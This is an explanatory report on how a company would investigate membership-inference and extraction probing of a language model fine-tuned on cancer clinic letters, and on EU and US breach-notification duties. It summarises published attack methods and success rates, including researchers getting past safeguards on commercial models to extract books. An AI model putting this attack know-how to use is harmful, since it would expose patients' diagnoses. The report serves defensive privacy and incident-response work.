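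How long the company keeps full prompts determines how far back it can investigate. If it deletes them after 30 days and discovers probing that began 90 days ago, it can't identify the people tested in the first 60 days. Keeping the prompts for a year would solve that problem but put far more patients at risk if someone stole the logs.

One compromise is to keep the full text briefly, then replace each prompt with its hash and keep the time, account and model version. The company could later check whether anyone had submitted one of its 40,000 letters word for word. It couldn't recognise a plausible reconstruction, or even an original with one comma changed, so it would miss the kind of prober it worries about most. Short prompts are also easy to recover from ordinary hashes by guessing. Someone with a list of names could add each name to "Does this patient have cancer?", hash the result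 and look for a match. A keyed hash, which can't be computed without a secret key, prevents this unless the key leaks.

When an incident begins, the company should suspend deletion broadly for a day or two, then narrow the hold to the suspected accounts and any others linked to them. NIST recommends following existing retention policies while considering the possibility of prosecution and the cost of storage. It also recommends that only authorised staff have access to incident records. The most sensitive record will be the investigators' own list of which people targeted by the probing were in the training data, because it identifies them as cancer patients.

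Saved weights need similar protection, because someone who stole them could test any number of letters on their own computer, where the company has no logs or limits. The company should encrypt the saved copy, keep it off any system that answers queries, and record each time an investigator uses it.

A patient may ask the company to delete their letter during the investigation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation exempts data needed to establish, exercise or defend legal claims from the right to erasure. That could justify keeping a sealed copy of the weights and the relevant log entries, but not further training on the letter. The company can remove the letter from its working dataset and keep a keyed hash of it in the manifest, which would still prove that the letter had been in the training data. It should tell the patient what it is keeping and why, and set a date to review whether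 it still needs the evidence.

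## Establishing what the prober learned

Once the hospital company has saved its logs and model, it can start working out which patients the prober may have exposed. It should first assess whether the probing could have worked. Published success rates range from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect, and much of the difference comes from how the developer trained the model.

### Weak results on large pretrained models

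In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns from a huge collection of general text. It usually sees each document only once, among millions of others, so a single document leaves little trace. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tested attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on a public text collection called the Pile, and found that most barely beat guessing.

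Other studies had reported much better results, with an AUC (area under the curve) of about 0.8. The AUC is the chance that a test gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains why those results are unreliable. The studies treated texts from before a model's training cutoff as members and newer texts as non-members, so a test could score well just by distinguishing old text from new. If the hospital company compared training letters from 2024 with unused letters from 2026, for example, a test might only be detecting the name of a new drug.

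Weak attacks could also have explained the poor results. The likelihood-ratio test needs many shadow models, and training even one large language model is expensive, so most researchers had used tests that take less computing. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, and ran the full test with 128 shadow models for each target. When they trained the models in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553.

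Even the test's most confident guesses were often wrong. Half the texts in the experiment were members of the training data. Of the 1,000 texts that the test rated most likely to be members for one model, 713 were. If only one text in 100 had been a member, similar guesses would have been right about 2% of the time.

The test worked better on models trained repeatedly on the same data. Its AUC on one model was 0.620 after a single pass through the training data and 0.744 after two passes through half as much data. On another model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Developers often make several passes when fine-tuning, so the test could also work well on the hospital company's model.

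A prober can also combine weak evidence. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership tests on large language models work, but only when they pool many documents. If a prober tested ten letters about one patient and each result multiplied the odds of membership by 1.5, the ten together would multiply them by about 58, provided the letters were independent. Letters about one patient share a lot of wording, so the real gain would be smaller.

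### Stronger results on fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning uses far fewer records than pretraining, and a prober can often obtain the general model that was fine-tuned. Comparing the two models corrects for letters that any model would predict easily. Shadow models allow the same correction, but the prober has to train them first.

In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (January 2026), Chen, Du and colleagues compared the models' losses over many short stretches of text, because a few unusual words can distort an average over the whole document. Across eleven datasets, their test found 14.6% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, while the best earlier test found 5.2%. Longer texts were easier to identify. On one dataset, the test found 1.9% of members from their first 64 tokens and 13.5% from 512 tokens, about the length of a one-page letter.

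*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) presents a test that looks only at words the fine-tuned model failed to predict. Training on a word the model already predicts well changes little, but training on one it gets wrong raises that word's probability noticeably, even if the model still ranks another word higher. On Wikipedia text, the test found 66.3% of the members of a small model's training data at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier test.

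On PubMed abstracts, the test found between 4.6% and 46.4% of members, depending on the model. These abstracts are only a rough substitute for clinic letters, which contain names, dates and personal histories.

Dataset size matters too. In another experiment, the AUC fell from 0.870 with 10,000 members to 0.797 with 50,000 and 0.724 with 250,000. The company's dataset of 40,000 letters is close to the 50,000-member case, so its size alone offers little protection.

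The two papers report very different results for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Chen and colleagues' test did no better than guessing, while Ilić and colleagues' found 82.6% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. The papers used different tests, training settings and texts, and any of these could explain the gap. The hospital company therefore has to measure its model's risk instead of taking a figure from a paper.

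### Full and low-rank fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. For a table of weights with m rows and n columns, full fine-tuning trains m × n numbers, while low-rank fine-tuning trains m × r + r × n, where the rank r is much smaller than m or n (*SOFT*, 2025). With 4,096 rows, 4,096 columns and a rank of 16, that is about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training fewer numbers gives the model less capacity to memorise individual records.

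Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned three models both ways on the same collection of news stories. The table shows the share of members their test found.

| Model | Full, at 1% false positives | Low-rank, at 1% | Full, at 0.1% | Low-rank, at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 82.6% | 1.5% | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% | 96.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% | 98.1% | 4.3% |

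They conclude that the method of fine-tuning matters more than the size of the model. Their results support this, but size still matters under low-rank fine-tuning, where the test found nearly 12 times as many members in the largest model as in the smallest. They also tried only one rank. Chen and colleagues tried several on a model with 2.8 billion weights, and found 1.8% of members at rank 8, 7.4% at rank 64 and 14.6% after full fine-tuning. Lower ranks also made the model slightly worse at predicting text, so some of the apparent protection may come from the model learning less.

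Low-rank fine-tuning does not guarantee privacy. In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2 this way on medical exam questions, and their membership tests reached an AUC of 0.775. Some earlier studies had found the method safe, but they made little use of the original model for comparison. Ran and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the full weights of both the original and fine-tuned models, and they note that commercial services don't return the internal measurements their tests use. Their result is therefore better evidence of what a thief could learn from a stolen copy of the hospital model than of what a customer could learn by querying it.

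### Books recovered from commercial models

A prober may also have obtained training text itself. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1, but not on the other two.

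Those figures were among the highest. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, although Claude produced at least 94% of four books, two of them out of copyright. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the results are not a ranking of the models by safety. As a check, they tried a novel published after the training cutoffs of all four models, and none could continue it.

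Newer models have since replaced all four. The results are also a poor guide to how much of a clinic letter a prober could recover, because famous books probably appear many times in web data and a letter might appear once. However, they show that a model can output long passages of training text even when it is available only through a commercial service with safeguards.

Ahmed and colleagues couldn't see the training data, so they used the length of a match as evidence of membership. Earlier researchers had accepted exact matches of 50 tokens, or about 38 words, because a model is extremely unlikely to produce that much of a specific text by chance. Ahmed and colleagues required at least 100 words. Their software finds runs of identical words in the same order, joins runs separated by only a few words that don't match, and discards any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words.

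The hospital company could use similar software, but the 100-word minimum would be a poor test of harm. A standard paragraph about chemotherapy's side effects might appear in thousands of letters and identify nobody, while eight words giving a patient's name and tumour would be a serious disclosure. The company should ignore passages that many letters share and search separately for short matches that contain names, dates or unusual details. It also has to check the prompt, because an answer that repeats a name the prober typed reveals much less than one that supplies the name unprompted.

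### How the operator tests for exposure

Unlike the prober, the company has a manifest of the letters in the training data. It can use this to check whether the prober could have told members from non-members using the answers the service returned.

1. **Match queries to the manifest.** Find out which people the prober tested and which of them are members.
2. **Match outputs to the training text.** Look for passages and personal details that the prober didn't already have.
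3. **Score each probed record.** Run membership tests using the outputs the prober saw.
4. **Compare with similar non-members.** Measure how often the same tests flag letters that the company never used for training.
5. **Check with canaries.** See whether the tests find invented letters that the company planted in the training data earlier.

The first step has to allow for inexact matches, because a prober may have reconstructed a letter from partial knowledge or altered it deliberately. Wen, Bansal and colleagues (2022) showed in *Canary in a Coalmine* that an altered image can reveal more about membership than the original. On one image collection, their altered queries found 22.0% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, while the standard likelihood-ratio test found 17.8%. The company should search for names, dates of birth, rare phrases and passages with similar meaning, as well as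 identical text. It should also group the results by patient, because one successful test on any of a patient's letters reveals the diagnosis.

In the third step, the company should score the text the prober sent, even if the original letter is available. Otherwise it might overestimate what someone learned from a poor reconstruction. If the service returned word probabilities, the company should include tests that compare the model with the general model it came from. A prober can make that comparison on their own computer, so the company can't rule it out just because it doesn't appear in the logs. If the service returned only text, a test that uses probabilities gives a worst case, which the company should report separately from the estimate for this prober.

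The non-members need to resemble the probed letters in clinic, date and length. Ilić and colleagues found that their test's false positives averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for non-members in general, so a test may flag a referral just because it is short. If the prober sent reconstructions, the company should make similar reconstructions of unused letters. Otherwise, the comparison would mix the effect of membership with the effect of rewriting.

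A simple way to check the comparison is to train a classifier on the words of the letters, without access to the model. If it can tell members from non-members, the two groups differ in some way unrelated to the model's training. Chen and colleagues included a check of this kind, and it scored close to 0.5 on the datasets they reported in detail.

The company also needs enough unused letters to estimate the false positive rate reliably. At a rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 would contain only one false positive on average. The company should set aside several thousand letters before training, because letters written later may differ in ways that make the test look better than it is.

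### An example with 600 people

Suppose investigators find from the logs that the prober tested one letter for each of 600 people, and from the manifest that 240 of them are members. On comparable letters, the best test the prober could have run has a true positive rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 1%. It would flag about 48 of the 240 members and about four of the 360 non-members, so about 93% of its flags would be correct.

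Now suppose only six of the 600 were members. The same test would flag about one member and six non-members, and only about 17% of its flags would be right.

| | 240 members among 600 | 6 members among 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged, on average | 48 | 1.2 |
| Non-members flagged, on average | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Share of flags that are right | 93% | 17% |
| Chance that an unflagged person is a member | 35% | 0.8% |

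In both cases, a flag multiplies the odds of membership by 20, because the test flags 20% of members and 1% of non-members. The odds rise from 2:3 to 40:3 in the first case, and from 1:99 to 20:99 in the second. The final probabilities differ because the prober's initial list had a much higher share of members in the first case, perhaps because it was a leaked set of appointments at a cancer clinic.

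The prober, unlike the company, may not know how good the list was, and so may not know whether to trust the flags. The company shouldn't dismiss the second case just because most of the flags are wrong. A flagged person's chance of being a member has still risen from 1% to 17%. An employer who acted on the flags would also turn away the people flagged by mistake, even though the company never had a letter about them.

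The test also missed 192 of the 240 members. The prober's estimate of their chance of membership would have fallen only from 40% to 35%, so the prober learned little about them from this test. But another test might flag different people. Because the company doesn't know which test or threshold the prober used, it should list the patients flagged by each plausible test and repeat the calculation at several thresholds.

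The assumed 20% is close to Ilić and colleagues' result for Llama-2 with low-rank fine-tuning. If the company had used full fine-tuning, and the test had performed as well as it did on the researchers' news stories, the test would have found about 238 of the 240 members. The company's training method can therefore matter more to the investigation than anything in the prober's queries.

### Measuring leakage with canaries

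Canaries let the company measure how well a test works without relying on patients' letters. Before training, it might invent 200 letters, add 100 of them, chosen at random, to the training data, and leave out the rest. Because the split is random, any consistent difference in how the model treats the two groups must come from training.

Rossi and colleagues use two kinds of canary. Average-case canaries are ordinary records, which show how much the model leaks about typical data. Worst-case canaries are random sequences of tokens, which models are especially prone to memorise. For the hospital company, average-case canaries could be letters about common cancers with routine treatment, and worst-case canaries could be letters containing long random reference codes. If the tests detected only the worst-case canaries, typical patients would probably be at lower risk, but the company should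 still worry about patients with very rare tumours or unusual histories.

A small number of canaries can't rule out a small leak. If a test detected none of the 100 canaries in the training data, its true positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. At that rate, it would correctly identify about seven of 240 patients whose records were in the training data.

A weak test can also give false reassurance. Rossi and colleagues adapted the likelihood-ratio test to account for how a model's losses on different words in a text tend to rise and fall together. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the adapted test detected up to 87.5 times as much memorisation as the standard one. The company should therefore use the strongest test it can run before concluding that little leaked, and should keep the canaries so it can repeat the test on any retrained model.

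The company can't add canaries to the training data after the probing, because they would measure a different model from the one that was probed. If it planted none before training, it has to rely on members and comparable non-members from its own files.

### Why extraction needs its own test

Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) proved in *Beyond Indistinguishability* that a model can resist membership tests without resisting extraction of its training text, and vice versa. This is because membership tests depend on how much training changed a text's probability, while extraction depends on how high that probability is after training, whatever it was before.

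Let p₀ be the chance that a model produces a passage without having been trained on it, and p₁ the chance after training on it. A membership test relies on a large ratio p₁ / p₀, while extraction requires a large p₁.

| Passage | p₀ | p₁ | Ratio | Membership | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard advice about chemotherapy | 50% | 52% | 1.04 | Hard to infer | Easy |
| Unusual patient history | 1 in a billion | 20 in a billion | 20 | Easier to infer | Very hard |

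Their proof uses differential privacy, whose strength depends on a number ε, with smaller values giving more protection. In the simplest form of the guarantee, the advantage of someone trying to tell whether a record was in the training data is at most

(e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1),

while the chance of reproducing a text is at most

e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀).

With ε = 0.1, the first limit is about 5%, which almost rules out membership inference. But if p₀ is 50%, the second limit is about 52%, so the guarantee still allows the model to output the passage half the time. With ε = 3 and p₀ at one in a billion, the second limit is only about 20 in a billion, which makes extraction very unlikely, but the first is about 90%, too high to usefully limit membership inference.

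This argument compares upper limits, and a real model might fall well below either. A simple case confirms the first half: a program can print the same paragraph every time, whatever its training data, and reveal nothing about membership. Hayes and colleagues' experiment supports the second half. Among the 713 members their test ranked highest, even the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

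Some researchers had found that the risks of membership inference and extraction rise together, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the kind of membership test used. A plain loss test favours text to which the model gives a high probability, and such text is also easier to extract. Tests that compare the model with a reference model correct for text that was easy to predict from the start, so their results match extraction less closely. An investigator who uses only these better tests could therefore miss passages that the model readily outputs.

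The company should run both kinds of check and count the prober's attempts. If the chance of extracting a passage in one attempt is p, the chance of getting it at least once in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A passage with a one-in-1,000 chance of appearing in a single attempt has about a 50% chance of appearing at least once in 700 attempts. If the company has the model's answers, it can search them for the passage. If it has only the prompts and the saved model, it can use this calculation to estimate which patients were most at risk.

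### What an investigation can't rule out

The company can confirm that a model disclosed a patient's details if the logged answer contains them. It can't prove that a prober learned nothing, because it can review only the queries it logged and linked to that prober. The prober may have sent others from an account nobody connected to the incident, or during a period whose logs no longer exist. Tests on a stolen copy of the weights would not appear in the logs either.

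The prober may also have information the company doesn't. A weak membership score might mean little to a stranger but convince a colleague who already suspects the diagnosis. The company can calculate how much a flag should change the odds, but it can't see the prober's starting odds or what they concluded.

A prober who saved the word probabilities can analyse them again when better tests appear, and may get a different result. This takes no new queries, so suspending the account doesn't prevent it. On the same fine-tuned model, Ilić and colleagues' test found almost four times as many members as the best earlier one. A similar improvement next year could expose a letter that looks safe now.

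For these reasons, "we found no evidence of exposure" is a much weaker statement than "no exposure occurred". The company should record which tests it ran, their error rates, the period its logs cover and what the prober could see. It should also record whether each patient had a confirmed disclosure of text, a likely disclosure of membership or a test that found nothing. Patients in the last group may still have been exposed, particularly if the test usually misses four out of five members.

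## Notifying authorities and the people affected

The hospital company's tests could take weeks, but EU law may give it only three days to report a breach. It has to decide whom to tell while it knows little about what the prober learned. If the model's answers included part of a patient's letter, the company almost certainly has to report the breach. If the prober only worked out that a letter was in the training data, the law is unsettled on whether the company has to report it.

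### When EU law requires a notice

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The regulation defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to" it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, explains in *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) that an accidental disclosure can still be a breach.

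What the controller must do depends on the risk to individuals:

- It must keep an internal record of every breach.
- Unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, it must notify its data-protection authority, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it (Article 33). A late notice has to explain the delay.
- If the breach is likely to cause a high risk, it must also tell the people affected without undue delay (Article 34).

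A controller doesn't have to tell individuals if encryption made the data unreadable, or if the controller has since removed the high risk. Neither exception helps much after probing, because the prober already has readable answers and may have saved them.

The EDPB treats a controller as aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. An MMD alert with a 14% chance of being an attack falls well short. Suppose the alert comes on Monday morning. At 3 p.m. on Tuesday, the hospital confirms that it doesn't treat the people in the letters. At 10 a.m. on Wednesday, the company's first tests show that the answers could have revealed who was in the training data. The 72 hours would probably end at 10 a.m. on Saturday, since weekends count. An authority might argue that the company already knew enough on Tuesday, so notifying by 3 p.m.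 on Friday would be safer. The company can't put off the deadline by investigating slowly, because the EDPB expects controllers to have measures to establish immediately whether a breach has occurred.

### Whether the model itself holds personal data

Under the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish data protection authority had requested, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it meets two conditions. It must be very unlikely that anyone could extract data about people in the training set directly from the model, including by methods that give only probable answers. It must also be very unlikely that queries could produce such data, whether or not the user was trying to get it. The Board rejected, as a general rule, the argument that nobody can obtain personal data from a trained model because it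 contains only numbers. Authorities judge each model separately and consider every method that someone is reasonably likely to use.

The law firm William Fry reads the first condition as covering membership inference. The Board also lists membership inference among the attacks developers should test their models against, along with attribute inference (working out an unknown detail about a person), exfiltration, regurgitation of training text, model inversion and reconstruction. Passing such a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covers.

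If an auditor could identify 20% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, the company would struggle to call the hospital model anonymous. Its weights would then be personal data, and their theft would be a breach even if the thief never ran the model. An authority could also take action against the model, up to ordering its deletion. But the opinion concerns when a model is anonymous, and doesn't settle whether each successful membership test is a breach.

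### Whether inferred membership is a disclosure

No court or regulator appears to have decided whether successful membership probing counts as a disclosure. The argument that it does is that the prober has used the company's service to learn something the company was supposed to keep confidential, such as the fact that a particular person had cancer treatment. It makes little difference to the patient that the company released no documents.

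The EU's Court of Justice has also interpreted sensitive data broadly. In 2022, it held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal sensitive data, because readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation. In 2024, it treated customers' orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though an order makes it only probable that the customer needs the medicine. A membership score likewise supports a deduction without proving it.

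However, each of those cases involved actual information about someone, such as a name or an order. A membership prober receives only word probabilities and infers membership from them on their own computer. The GDPR also requires a breach of *security*, and a customer who requests probabilities that the company offers to everyone hasn't bypassed any protection. Finally, almost every model responds slightly differently to its training data than to other data, so operators would be reporting breaches constantly if any change in the odds of membership counted as a disclosure.

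The argument about security is the weakest of these. The GDPR requires protection appropriate to the risk, and the EDPB says a security incident doesn't have to involve an outside attack. A company that sells word probabilities from a model trained on cancer letters, without testing the model against a well-known attack, may have failed to provide adequate security even if the prober only used the service as designed.

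Deciding how much evidence counts is a more serious difficulty, but the GDPR's risk test could help. In the example with 240 members among 600 people, a flag raised a person's chance of membership from 40% to 93%, which an employer could easily act on, while the lack of a flag barely changed that chance from 40%. The table applies both interpretations to the company's possible findings.

| Finding | If inferred membership is a disclosure | If it isn't |
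|---|---|---|
| An answer contains part of an identifiable patient's letter | Tell the authority and the patient | The same |
| 240 of the 600 people tested are members, and about 93% of flags are right | Tell the authority and the patients | Record a security incident; no notice required |
| Six of the 600 are members, and about 17% of flags are right | Tell the authority; ask whether to tell the six | Record a security incident; no notice required |
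| The test wrongly flags someone who isn't a member | No duty to that person, because the company never held their letter | The same |

The last row shows a gap in the law. Neither interpretation would entitle a wrongly flagged person to a notice, even if an employer acted on the flag.

For the hospital model, the company should treat inferred membership as a disclosure, because the information is a cancer diagnosis and failing to give a required notice can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Board advises controllers to notify if they are in doubt. Reporting to the authority unnecessarily takes some staff time and is embarrassing, but an unnecessary letter can distress a patient, so in borderline cases the company should ask the authority for advice before writing to patients. The authority can also order the company to write to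 them.

The developer of a general chatbot trained on public web pages could reasonably decide not to notify anyone, because membership in that kind of training data is rarely sensitive. It could record why it considered a risk unlikely.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission proposed looser reporting rules in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Controllers would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so. They would report through a single EU entry point, as Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* explains.

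The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the Council kept the higher threshold and the longer deadline but replaced the EU entry point with one in each country. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that it also kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data.

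None of this is law. Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027, and must then negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (Diario Sabemos, 2026) stresses that no existing right or duty has changed automatically.

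| | Law in force | Council's position |
|---|---|---|
| When to notify the authority | Unless a risk is unlikely | When a high risk is likely |
| Deadline after becoming aware | 72 hours | 96 hours |
| Where to report | Data-protection authority | National entry point |
| When to tell individuals | When a high risk is likely | When a high risk is likely |

A draft of the Council's text from June, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would keep the duty to record every breach. It would also have the EDPB propose lists of situations that are and are not likely to cause a high risk, and the Commission could then adopt those lists. If the final law includes such lists, an entry on membership inference could resolve much of the current uncertainty.

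The higher threshold would make little difference to a breach that clearly exposed cancer diagnoses, because the company would have to report it either way. It would matter more for weak or disputed inferences. Today, a company that thinks six patients face some risk has to tell the authority, which can disagree about how serious the risk is and order the company to inform the patients. Under the Council's position, the company could decide that the risk wasn't high and tell nobody. The authority might then learn of the breach only if it later asked for the company's records.

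The Council also assumes that a model can retain sensitive data. Cornelißen reports that developers who find such data in a model by accident would have to delete it or, if that proved impossible, keep it out of the model's answers. The exception covers only data that ended up in training incidentally, so it wouldn't help a company that deliberately trained a model on 40,000 cancer letters.

### Incident reports under the AI Act

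The EU's AI Act separately requires reporting of serious incidents. *Responding to AI Incidents*, by Bruder, Lilley and Driscoll, reproduces the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes breaches of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a serious personal data breach could qualify.

The duty to report depends on the type of AI. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, have had to report serious incidents without undue delay. Fine-tuning someone else's model on 40,000 letters wouldn't normally put the hospital company in that group.

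Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems generally have 15 days to report a serious incident. But Noerr's *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* (2026) reports that EU institutions agreed in May 2026 to postpone the compliance deadlines for these systems. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* gives the Council's March position as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The Council gave final approval to the AI amendments on 29 June 2026, and they took effect in July. EUbusiness' summary of them, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), mentions no change to incident reporting.

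The 15-day duty will therefore probably have little practical effect until the postponed rules apply. Even then, it might not cover a tool that only drafts letters, unless the tool counts as a medical device. The company's GDPR duties apply now in any case.

### Duties between the supplier and the hospital

Which organisation has to notify the authority depends on whose data the prober exposed. The company chose to train a product on the 40,000 letters, so it is probably the controller for that training, perhaps jointly with the clinics that supplied them. If someone probes the model for those letters, the company has to notify the authority itself. The patients in the letters may never have visited the hospital whose account the prober used.

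If the prober instead reads a letter in a hospital's document store, the hospital is the controller and the company is probably its processor, an organisation that handles data on a controller's behalf. A processor must tell the controller about any breach without undue delay. It doesn't have to assess the risk first, because that is the controller's job. The Board considers the controller aware of the breach once the processor has told it. If the company discovers the breach at 9 a.m. on Monday and tells the hospital at 5 p.m., the hospital has until 5 p.m. on Thursday to notify the regulator.

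"Without undue delay" leaves room for argument, so the contract should set a deadline, perhaps 24 hours. It should also specify who writes to patients and require both sides to share logs, because the hospital knows whom it treats but only the company knows whose letters were in the training data.

A hospital also has duties before anything goes wrong. If a model contains personal data, the EDPB expects an organisation that deploys it to check that the developer didn't obtain or use the data unlawfully. The check should cover the source of the data and any findings by a court or authority, and should be more thorough when deployment is riskier. A hospital buying this model should also ask for the results of the company's membership tests.

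One incident can require several reports. Alvarez & Marsal (2026) note that the NIS2 directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, sets a 24-hour reporting deadline for some incidents. They warn that separate teams may send authorities conflicting accounts. The company and the hospital should therefore keep one shared list of facts and record when they confirmed each one.

### Duties in the United States

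The US has no single equivalent of the GDPR. Its main notification duties differ in whom they cover and how easily they apply to inferred information.

| Rule | Who must notify | Main deadline | Does it cover inferred membership? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law | Healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors | 60 days after discovery to tell patients | Plausibly |
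| Federal Trade Commission's health breach rule | Health apps and similar services outside HIPAA | 60 days after discovery | Possibly, but untested |
| State breach laws | Most organisations holding residents' data | Varies; 30 days in California | Often doubtful |
| Securities disclosure rule | Companies listed in the US | Four business days after deciding an incident is material | Only if it matters to investors |

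HIPAA probably fits the hospital case best. Its definition of disclosure includes "divulging in any manner", and it presumes that an impermissible disclosure is a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the information has been compromised. The organisation's assessment must cover whether anyone actually acquired or viewed the data. A company whose own tests show that 93% of flags are right would struggle to show that the probability is low. But if the clinics had removed identifying details to HIPAA's standard before training, the letters would no longer be protected health information and the rule normally wouldn't apply.

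A contractor must tell the healthcare provider about a breach, and the provider tells patients unless its contract with the contractor says otherwise. Both must act without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days at the latest. Breaches that affect at least 500 people also require a prompt report to the federal health department.

The Federal Trade Commission has said that its rule can cover health information inferred from other data, such as purchases. That guidance mainly concerns inferences a company makes about its users, so it isn't clear how the rule treats inferences by an outsider.

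Most state breach laws apply when someone acquires computerised data that combines a name with a specified item, such as a bank account number or, in many states, medical information. A prober who already knows the name and infers the diagnosis may not have acquired any such data. California's general privacy law treats some inferences as personal information, but the state's breach law has no similar wording. The securities rule doesn't depend on how the prober learned the information. A publicly traded company would have to disclose the incident if the resulting lawsuits or lost customers were important enough to investors.

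### Writing a notice before the extent is known

The GDPR lets a controller report to the authority in phases, so the company doesn't need a complete account within 72 hours. The first report should cover what happened, the approximate number of people and records, the likely consequences and the company's response. In the larger example, the company could report that the prober tested letters about 600 people, that 240 of them were in the training data, and that it has not yet found letter text in any of the model's answers. The company should also state how far back its logs go.

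Bruder and colleagues point out that regulators may have little experience of AI incidents. When notifying them, the company should therefore explain membership inference in a sentence or two and avoid relying on terms such as "AUC". It should also say plainly that it is treating inferred membership as a disclosure although the law is unsettled.

A first letter to one of the 240 patients might read:

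> Someone used our letter-drafting service to test whether it had learned from letters about particular people. They tested a letter about you, and one of your clinic letters was among those we used to develop the service. They may have been able to work out that you were a patient at the clinic, and so what it treated you for. We have not found any text from your letter in the answers they received, but our records of those answers go back only to 14 September, so we cannot rule out that they received some. We do not yet know who did this or why. We have suspended the accounts involved, but we cannot take back any answers they have saved. We will write again by 9 November, even if we have learned nothing more. If anyone uses this information against you, or if you have questions, please call the clinic on its usual number.

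The letter doesn't name the disease, in case someone else opens it. For the same reason, the clinic should send it in an ordinary envelope to an address the patient has agreed to. The company should add the contact details of its data protection officer, if it has one, and any steps the patient can take.

The notice gives the date of the oldest record so that patients have an idea of how much the company was able to check. It leaves out the common phrase "we have no evidence that anyone misused your information", which could be true simply because nobody had looked.

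The company should give the authority the figure of 240 members out of 600, but leave it out of patients' letters and public statements. If the figure were published, the prober could learn that a previously uncertain guess about a patient is about 93% reliable.

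## Choosing between filters, unlearning, retraining and withdrawal

Changing the model cannot erase what a prober has already learned. If the hospital company deleted its model tonight, the prober in the example of 600 people would still have about 52 flagged names and any word probabilities they had saved. The prober could combine those probabilities with new data, as Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues point out in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026). A remedy protects patients only against further queries, so the company should judge each one by how many future exposures it would prevent and how much it would burden the clinics.

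Cisco's incident-response team gives rough times for most of the options. They are one practitioner's estimates, and a small model could take much less.

| Remedy | Cisco's estimate | Effect on the letters' influence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Days | None; it stays in the weights | Doesn't stop tests that use word probabilities |
| Approximate unlearning | No estimate | Reduces it, or only hides it | Hard to verify |
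| Repeating the fine-tuning | Weeks | Eliminates it for removed letters only | A prober can compare the old and new models |
| Retraining the base model | Months | The same, for data used in pretraining | Pointless if the data entered at fine-tuning |
| Withdrawal | Immediate | Ends new queries to the model | Hospitals lose the tool |

### Output filters

An output filter checks each answer before the user receives it and blocks or rewrites anything that looks sensitive. If the filter matches answers against the training letters, its refusals reveal who is a member. A safer long-term rule is to remove any name, date of birth or patient number that didn't appear in the clinician's prompt or in a document the clinician may open. This rule treats members and non-members alike, but it would need exceptions for disease names that contain surnames, such as Hodgkin lymphoma, and it could miss an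 unusual medical history with no name attached.

A filter doesn't stop tests that use word probabilities, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without it. Filtering alone is reasonable when a model occasionally quotes its training text but membership reveals nothing private. For the hospital model, a filter mainly reduces the risk during the weeks it takes to carry out a better remedy.

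### Exact unlearning

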